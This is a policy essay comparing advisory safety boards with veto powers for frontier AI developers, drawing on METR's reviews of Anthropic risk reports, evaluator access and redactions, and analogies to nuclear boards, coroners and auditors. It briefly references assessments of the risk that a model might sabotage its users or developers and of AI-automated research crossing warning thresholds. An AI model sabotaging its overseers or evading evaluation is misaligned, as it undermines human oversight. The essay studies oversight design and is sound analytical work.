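METR recommended that future surveys offer an answer such as "<1% chance", include more people, report how long each had used the model, and use neutral wording. It also suggested reporting other measures of progress, such as how much the company spends on AI research and how efficient its algorithms are becoming.

METR has given the clearest public account of what Anthropic accepted. It wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR expected the company to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" where the report described the software improvements. It dropped those two complaints from the second review but kept its other objections, including every objection to the reasoning that it considered significant.

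The expected changes would make Anthropic's description of its evidence more accurate but would not strengthen the evidence. They were worth making because a reader of the original would have thought the staff were unanimous. But METR's larger recommendations were for future work, and Anthropic left them unanswered. It had no duty to say whether or when it would adopt them, whereas the law requires the Energy Secretary to respond to a safety board's recommendations.

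METR had done the same in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR (2026) advised readers to rely on its review of the first version, because that was the version it originally received. Publishing both reviews prevents a company from quietly correcting a mistake and making the criticism look baseless.

The May review took 63 days from its official start to publication, which is quick compared with the nuclear board's procedure. By the time METR published it, however, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

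Anthropic's next *Risk Report*, for August 2026, introduced a new threshold for the automation of AI research and changed how the company handles redactions and reviews. METR's criticism may have contributed to these changes. Anthropic also had its own reasons, because it had already written that it expected judgements like the one in the survey to become "substantially more ambiguous".

The two organisations later disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, a more important question than survey design. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A voluntary reviewer can publish such a judgement but cannot make the company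 adopt it or explain why it disagrees.

### More access and more redactions

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could veto the publication of METR's reviews, though it did not veto the May review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also made no redactions to an October review of another part of the August report, and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. But a veto can influence a reviewer even if it is never used, and METR had said in May that it wanted to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

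On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic kept the right to redact. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic used that right extensively in the first major assessment under this kind of access. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

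The reason is plausible, and arguably concerns safety as well as commercial interests. METR could say that evidence was missing, and it printed a table of what it could and could not discuss. But it also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would have been most useful. The nuclear board must also keep some information from the public, but Congress gave it the right to see that information, while METR's access comes from Anthropic, which can decide not to renew it.

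In its policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews from outsiders, not to have every report reviewed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

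METR has also worked with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment early in 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The three companies also took part by choice.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they examine and should not depend on them financially. Yet it has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A firm with that much at stake in a partnership might hesitate to embarrass its partner. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for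 what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove in public. That would make it harder for a company to answer vaguely, because evaluators would report whether a particular claim was true.

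### Proposals for an AI safety board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in the journal PNAS, with the National Transportation Safety Board as one of his models. The cyber board that investigated Microsoft showed that a government could set up a similar body for software, and that the next government could easily dismiss its members. In 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a body that would expose AI companies that go ahead without answering it, which is closer to the advise-and-respond model.

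In late 2026, the most prominent American plans relied on evaluators inside the companies instead of a standing board. Evaluators can see a model while the company is still training it, which an accident investigator cannot do. But they normally work for one developer at a time, under terms the developer has agreed to. A board could compare companies and keep asking about a recommendation after an evaluator's contract ends.

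### Amodei's plan for a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have much more than advisory power. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training that it judged too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

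This plan combines a veto with a power to delay. The waiting period is meant to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their successors with little human involvement. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this waiting period. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks it would let authoritarian states get ahead.

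Amodei's argument for acting in *Policy on the AI Exponential* is about speed. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. A board that had to wait 45 or 90 days for a reply could also be too slow, because a company might train and start using a new model before its answer about the old one was due. A compulsory wait would pause the project while people argued about it.

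A blocking power would also have changed what followed from METR's November review. Anthropic was free to carry on after reading that its models might have crossed a warning threshold, but under Amodei's plan it might first have had to persuade a government to let it continue. It is less certain that officials would use the power, as FINMA's caution over Credit Suisse suggests.

According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), the proposal got a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or its largest companies, shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and a waiting period, so a law requiring both would be easier for it to meet than for a newcomer. The secret testing framework gives some reason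 for this concern, since the large developers learned about those rules before their smaller competitors did.

But a limit on using the strongest models to build stronger ones would restrain the leading company most, and Anthropic was among the leaders. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Their support makes the plan look less like one company's scheme to hold back its rivals, although one would also expect it if the big developers stood to gain as a group.

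Other critics think the plan leaves the industry with too much control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but argues that the companies in the race should not set its pace. He wants the public to stop entrusting so much power to people like Amodei. This is an argument for stronger outside control, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's position.

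Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so a law on AI may have a better chance than before. The capture objection will apply to any such law that restricts who may train or release a model. It applies less to an advisory board that can only demand answers, because such a board cannot keep a competitor's model off the market. Companies would still care who sat on it.

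## Which features made advice count, and how an AI board could use them

The seven bodies below differ in much more than whether anyone has to answer them.

| Board | Who must answer | Deadline | Access right | If the recipient is silent | Who appoints members | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear board | Energy Secretary | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | Yes, but obstructed in 2026 | No penalty | President and Senate | Secretaries accepted most advice; some accepted work is years late |
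| NASA's panel | Nobody, though NASA usually replies | None | None | The panel can tell Congress | NASA's Administrator | The panel closed 119 of 126 recommendations, some before NASA finished the work |
| US transport board | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Yes | A bad public grade | President and Senate | It closed 67 recommendations as acceptable in 2025 and nine as unacceptable |
| US chemical board | Heads of EPA and the Labor Department | 180 days | Yes, after a serious release | A reminder, then a bad grade | President and Senate | By 2017 recipients had completed about two thirds to its satisfaction |
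| US cyber board | Nobody | None | None | Nothing | Department of Homeland Security | Microsoft said it was acting on the advice; the government dismissed the board |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, by its own promise | 60 days | What Meta provides | Public criticism | Meta at first, later mainly the board | The board could confirm at least partial action on about a third |
| Coroners in England and Wales | Anyone they send a report to | 56 days | Yes, for the inquest | A place on a public list | Local councils, with national approval | Half the expected replies were online in one study |

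A legal duty to respond does not explain the results by itself, since deadlines mostly produced letters rather than changes. Recipients acted most readily when the remedy was specific and cheap, such as a single-use locking ring. They also acted when somebody with power over them was watching, as when Microsoft's president testified before Congress, or when a board criticized them publicly, as the chemical board did with Didion Milling.

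Access and the method of appointment also mattered, because they affected what a board could see and whether it had enough members to operate. But the seven bodies differ in too many ways to show which feature made the difference, so these conclusions are informed guesses.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

The British government accepted, at least in part, 93 percent of the recommendations made by its spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, according to the office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025). A board can reach a figure like that by leaving out recommendations it expects the recipient to reject. Suppose its staff find ten problems and the recipient would agree to fix six. If the board writes up all ten, its acceptance rate is 60 percent. If it writes up only those six, the rate rises to 100 percent with no gain in safety. The nuclear board could do this at its private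 draft stage without outsiders knowing.

Recipients also accept recommendations and then fail to carry them out. Britain's Cabinet Office and Ministry of Justice agreed to a series of improvements to public inquiries but did not make them, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office and MoJ have failed to fulfil pledge*. Some departments could not prove that they had done anything specific in response to an inquiry.

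In *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?*, Elston and Zhang followed 524 actions that the British government had accepted from the parliamentary committee on public spending. By November 2020, departments had reported 93.7 percent as done. The researchers lacked the resources to check the work itself, but they found signs of exaggeration. For example, the Department of Health accepted a recommendation to set up a complaints process for people with personal budgets for social care. It moved its deadline three times, then reported the action as complete without the appeal system it had promised.

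Even when an agency completes a safety improvement, the board may not have caused it. The U.S. Code requires the nuclear board to tell Congress each year which safety improvements resulted from its own activities, and to list the year's other improvements separately. This is the right distinction, but the board has to assess its own influence.

### When Victoria made replies compulsory

The Australian state of Victoria has come closest to testing a duty to respond. Since November 2009, public bodies there have had to answer a coroner's recommendations in writing within three months, though ministers are exempt. The court publishes the answers online.

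Those answers can be vague. In *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014) instead asked the recipients directly what they had done and why, on average 13 months after the recommendation. Ninety of the 153 organisations they approached took part, and those 90 had received 164 recommendations.

| What the organisation did | Recommendations | Share |
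|---|---|---|
| Acted because of the coroner | 60 | 37% |
| Took the same action for another reason | 59 | 36% |
| Did not take the action | 45 | 27% |

Counting completed actions would have given the coroners 119 successes, or 73 percent, but only about half of those were their doing. In many of the other cases, the organisation had investigated the death itself and fixed the problem before the coroner made a recommendation, which took almost three years on average. But six times an organisation said it had acted early because it expected the recommendation, so the coroners had some influence that can't be measured by counting replies.

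The organisations took 60 actions because of a coroner, and rated the compulsory, published reply as an important reason for 31 of them. They rated reputational risk as important for 37, and preventing more deaths for 56. The duty to reply seems to have added some pressure, mostly on organisations that already saw a reason to act. Replying was also cheap, with 79 percent of the organisations putting the cost below $20,000.

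These figures are probably too favourable, because the organisations were describing their own conduct. The study also has no comparison group. An earlier survey, published in 2008, found that Victorian organisations had accepted or partly accepted 39 percent of coroners' recommendations, almost the same share as under the new duty. That is discouraging, but the earlier researchers could not classify the response to another 34 percent, so the comparison does not show whether the duty changed anything.

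More recent evidence about publicity comes from England and Wales, where the judiciary now names recipients that have not answered a coroner. The first list in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) covers almost all of 2024 and has 25 reports, including one sent to the website Quora. The next three lists cover about six months each and have 12, nine and three reports. Recipients may have begun replying to stay off the list, or coroners' offices may have got better at chasing them. The lists also don't capture every late reply. The law firm TLT cites a broader count in which 25.2 percent of replies were overdue in July 2025, and adds that coroners have no power to test a recipient's claim to have already fixed the problem.

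### What auditors find when they go back

Audit offices also give governments advice they can refuse, and many later check what governments did with it. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors checked the recommendations in its 2021 special reports. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Important improvements in central government operations* (2026) describes a similar check of 31 audits. American figures come from GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* and *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026).

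| Source | Recommendations | Carried out | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Auditors | 234, from 2021 | 76%, fully or in most respects | The auditors |
| Swedish National Audit Office | 158, from 2021–2022 | Almost 80% | The auditors |
| GAO, cybersecurity | Over 4,000, since 2010 | About 84% | The auditors |
| GAO, duplication and cost savings | 2,148, since 2011 | 72%, fully | The auditors |
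| GAO, COVID-19 | 484, since 2020 | Over half | The auditors |
| Elston and Zhang, British spending committee | 524 accepted actions, 2010–2012 | 93.7% | The departments |

The highest figure is the recipients' own assessment. It also covers only actions that the government had accepted, so some of the gap would remain even if the departments had been strictly honest. Time also affects the figures, since agencies have had up to 15 years to deal with GAO's cybersecurity advice and only five for its pandemic advice. None of these figures shows that the auditors caused the change. Auditors also typically ask for better management or records, which is easier to grant than a delay to a profitable product.

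Checking whether recommendations have been carried out is not enough by itself to ensure that they are. For *Are Performance Audits Useful?* (2016), Torres, Yetano and Pina sent questionnaires to 112 European audit bodies in 2012. Of the 55 that answered, 44 examined how well public bodies perform, and the researchers grouped these 44 by similar practices. All nine bodies in the French group said they checked on their recommendations, but only two said that the organisations they audited generally carried them out. In the group containing the British and Nordic bodies, 11 of 12 said they checked, and nine said their recommendations were generally carried out.

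Parliaments may explain part of the difference. Most of the French bodies said parliament rarely or never discussed their reports. The German and Austrian bodies followed up less often, but ten of the 11 said parliament usually debated their findings, and nine said governments often made reforms as a result. These are small groups of auditors judging their own influence, but their answers fit the American cases, in which a board had more influence when Congress paid attention to its work.

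Many audit offices track what happens to their recommendations but do not publish it. In a survey reported in INTOSAI Journal's *Closing the Audit Loop*, from the international association of audit offices, 72 percent tracked this and only 45 percent published it. Trials could provide better evidence. The OECD's *Enhancing the Oversight Impact of Chile’s Supreme Audit Institution* proposes two pilots, one with a meeting to explain findings before the follow-up begins and one with more flexible deadlines.

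### Comply or explain

Many listed companies already have a duty that resembles the advise-and-respond model. Under "comply or explain" rules, a company must either follow each item in a code of good governance or tell its shareholders why it does not. Shareholders then decide whether the explanation is good enough.

In practice, many explanations are poor. The FRC, the British regulator, notes in its guidance *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) that companies still preferred "tick-box compliance" to good reporting. *'Comply or explain' in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK* (2014) reports insufficient explanations from listed companies in those countries.

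*Firm performance and comply or explain disclosure in corporate governance* scored Danish companies on what they disclosed and compared the scores with their profits. Companies with higher scores earned higher returns. The link held for advice on choosing directors and paying executives, but not for advice on risk management and internal control, the area closest to safety. Successful companies may have more staff to write good explanations, so the link does not show that explaining decisions improves a company's performance. The study recommends penalties for poor explanations and for companies that falsely say they comply.

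An AI board that only counted replies would face the same problem, so someone would have to judge whether each reply addressed the finding.

### Three weeks before a release

Suppose a frontier AI developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. It argues that the model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon, because a filter blocks dangerous questions. On 8 February a safety board finds that the developer has tested the filter only in English. The board wants the developer to test it in the 20 languages that customers use most, and fix any failures, before the release.

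The middle column below applies the nuclear board's 530-day timetable, assuming that the developer accepts at once and that notices are published without delay. The last column shows one possible redesign, in which the reply is due before release.

| Step | Nuclear board's timetable | Redesigned timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Board sends its draft | 8 February 2027 | 8 February 2027 |
| Developer comments | By 10 March | By 11 February |
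| Board issues the recommendation | 10 March | 12 February |
| Developer accepts or refuses | By 24 April | By 19 February |
| Developer sends a plan | By 23 July | With its reply |
| Board publishes a judgement of the reply | No deadline | By 22 February |
| Developer finishes the work | By 22 July 2028 | Before release, if it accepts |

If the AI board followed the nuclear board's timetable, the model would go on sale nine days before the board could issue its recommendation. The developer could accept the recommendation in April, send an excellent plan in July and leave the filter untested in Swahili until the summer of 2028 without missing a deadline.

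By then the model would be long out of date. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If evenly spaced, those releases were about 16 days apart. At that pace, the developer in the example would release three more models before its reply was due and about 31 before the work was due. Few companies could sustain that pace, and closely related models might share much of the same safety argument. But even a developer that released one major model every three months would release five more before July 2028.

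Under the redesigned timetable, the developer has 11 days to decide what to do. It might postpone the release and run the tests, release the model on time for English-speaking users only, or refuse, perhaps because other tests show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge in any language. Refusing for that reason could be a good answer, and the board would have until 22 February to say so. If the board thought the answer was bad, directors, customers and reporters would have a week to read both sides, though the decision would still be the developer's.

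A board working this fast will make more mistakes. METR needed 63 days for its spring review of Anthropic's report, so a new board could not start from nothing on 8 February. The developer would have to hand over its safety argument perhaps two months before release, and the board's staff would need to follow the tests as they happened. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the board might review the method early and leave only the final results for the last three weeks.

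### The same finding, sent to a regulator

Now suppose the board writes to a regulator with the power to delay a release, recommending that it order the tests. On the nuclear timetable, the regulator answers by 24 April, almost eight weeks after the model went on sale. It could then restrict the model, but people and businesses would already depend on it. On the shorter timetable, it answers by 19 February, leaving ten days before the release to hear the developer's side and write an order that will survive in court.

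A regulator in that position would be tempted to reply that it was looking into the matter. The Energy Department used an unfinished rulemaking in much the same way in 2020. The law could require the regulator either to order a delay or to state, with reasons, that it will let the release go ahead while it investigates. If it chose the second option, it would be on record as having accepted the risk.

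The regulator is better placed to act on the wider problem, because the developer can repair only its own filter. A regulator can require every developer to test in several languages, including companies whose safety arguments the board has never read. Such a rule might take years, as OSHA's record on reactive chemicals suggests, but it would not need to be ready by 1 March. The board could write to the developer about the model and to the regulator about the rule, and send each a copy of the other's letter.

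In late 2026 no American agency had clear authority to hold back an AI model's release for safety reasons, so an American board would have to rely mainly on the developer's response to its recommendations.

### Choices in designing an AI board

The law would have to name the person who must answer a recommendation. "The developer" is too vague, because a company can leave the reply to its communications staff. A chief executive who has to sign the reply is likely to read it, and sending a copy to the company's directors makes it harder for the chief executive to keep a disagreement with the safety board private.

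It would also have to settle what happens if the developer has not replied by 19 February. If there is no consequence, the developer can release the model on 1 March without ever replying. A stricter rule would forbid the release until the developer had replied. The board could then delay a release but not veto it, because the developer could end the delay at any time by sending a refusal with reasons.

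The effect of requiring a reply would depend largely on what counts as one. The rule would achieve little if a single line were enough, but a board that could keep rejecting replies as inadequate would effectively have a veto. One compromise is to require an answer to each finding and let the board return an incomplete reply once, within two days.

A board's access to information needs protection from objections by the lawyers of the organization it advises. An AI law could send disputes like the Energy Department's to a judge and require the developer to provide the material in the meantime. It could also make delay hurt the developer more than the board by tying access to the release date. If a developer handed over its test results five days late, it would have to postpone the model's release by five days.

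Vacancies can disable a board, just as a lack of access can. Members could be allowed to stay until their successors arrive, as members of the nuclear board once were. Limiting this to one extra year would ensure some turnover. Congress could also divide the appointments between the President and its own leaders, so that no single office could empty the board by failing to fill seats. As a last resort, when the board lacks a quorum, the law could require a reply to findings signed by its technical director.

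Some dangers need a response in less than 11 days. If a model already in use is helping criminals break into hospital computers, the board needs an answer within a day or two, and its letter should go at the same time to an official who can act if the company does not. The law should set that deadline, which the nuclear board's emergency procedure does not do. Requiring a majority vote for urgent letters, and a yearly count of them, would discourage a board that might be tempted to call everything urgent.

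Publishing the whole finding could help attackers. On 12 February the board could announce only that it had found a gap in the filter's testing, and share the languages and the successful questions only with the developer, the regulator and a few legislators. It could publish the rest once the developer had fixed the problem.

Someone also has to decide what to redact. Anthropic made that decision for METR's October assessment. If the board decided instead, on grounds listed in the law, the developer would need a quick way to appeal, since the board might underestimate the value of a trade secret. But whether the developer accepted or refused a recommendation should always be public.

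### The case for advice alone

The argument from expertise is that outsiders know enough to question a release but not enough to decide on it. A board can notice that a model wasn't tested in some language, but the developer's staff have worked with the model for months, and the board is badly placed to weigh that gap against everything else they know. Victoria's coroners had the same problem. In 18 of the 45 cases where an organisation did not act on a recommendation, it said the recommendation was not workable, and in 16 it said the recommendation was not relevant to its business. Some of those reasons were probably excuses, but a coroner with the power to make recommendations binding could have imposed the mistaken ones.

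But the people who know most about a model also gain most from releasing it. Whoever holds a veto doesn't need to know more than they do, because it can require them to make their case and refuse if they fail. NASA did this when it brought Starliner home without its crew.

An advisory board can also act quickly. It can send a letter in four days because the letter takes away nobody's rights, while a body that can block a product worth billions has to hear both sides, keep records for a court and expect an appeal. But an adviser has to be quick, because the release goes ahead if its letter is late. If the body has a veto, the model isn't released until it decides, so a slow decision delays the developer and its customers but does not expose anyone to the danger.

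Supporters of advisory boards also want the developer alone to remain responsible. If a board had approved the model and an attack followed, the developer could point to the approval. When the board only advises, the developer makes the decision and takes the blame for it. This is a good reason to write the law carefully, but a weaker one against a veto, because a law can provide that approval does not excuse the developer. Holding a developer responsible also works only if it can pay for the damage, and no developer could compensate the victims of a large epidemic.

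### The case for a veto

The best argument for a veto is that some harm cannot be undone. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, although it cannot reverse what people have already done with it. Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the developer cannot recall them, and public criticism is of little use. This argument could justify a veto over publishing the weights of a company's most capable models, but not over every release.

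Commercial pressure is another reason to consider a veto. If the developer in the example waits until April and a competitor releases a similar model in March, the developer loses customers, even if both companies would have preferred to wait. Requiring the developer to reply to a board doesn't stop the competitor from releasing first, whereas a veto can hold both companies to the same standard. However, a country's veto binds only companies under its jurisdiction. A fixed waiting period for everyone, which Amodei has proposed for one step in AI development, would also reduce the pressure to release first, and officials wouldn't have to judge each model.

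Some recipients ignore the law. The Energy Department repeatedly missed its deadlines in 2026, and a developer might do the same. The obvious remedy is a penalty for silence, a much smaller step than a veto. Courts can fine a company for every day it fails to answer, but would find it harder to do that to a member of the Cabinet. Auditors disagree about how much penalties matter. In the survey by Torres and colleagues, ten of the 12 British and Nordic bodies thought that a lack of consequences did little to weaken their advice, while eight of the 11 German and Austrian bodies thought it did weaken theirs.

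A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that the board's objection is right. Let *a* be the chance that the developer releases the model anyway when the objection is right, and *b* the chance that it does so when the objection is wrong. *H* is the expected harm from releasing the flawed model, and *D* is the cost of delaying a sound one. If the board blocks every model it objects to, a veto does better than advice when

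*p* × *a* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *D*.

Suppose the board's objections are right one time in five. If developers go ahead 90 percent of the time whether or not the board is right, a veto is better than advice once the harm from ignoring a correct objection is more than four times the harm from a needless delay. If they still ignore 90 percent of the mistaken objections but only 30 percent of the correct ones, the first harm has to be more than 12 times the second. Advice therefore does best when developers can tell good objections from bad ones and are willing to act on the good ones, and a duty to give reasons is meant to encourage both.

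The harm from an ordinary product fault may well be below both thresholds. The harm from a model that could help start an epidemic would be far above them, so a veto would be better than advice even if the developer were very responsive. But this calculation assumes that officials would use the veto whenever the board objected, which the Credit Suisse case makes doubtful.
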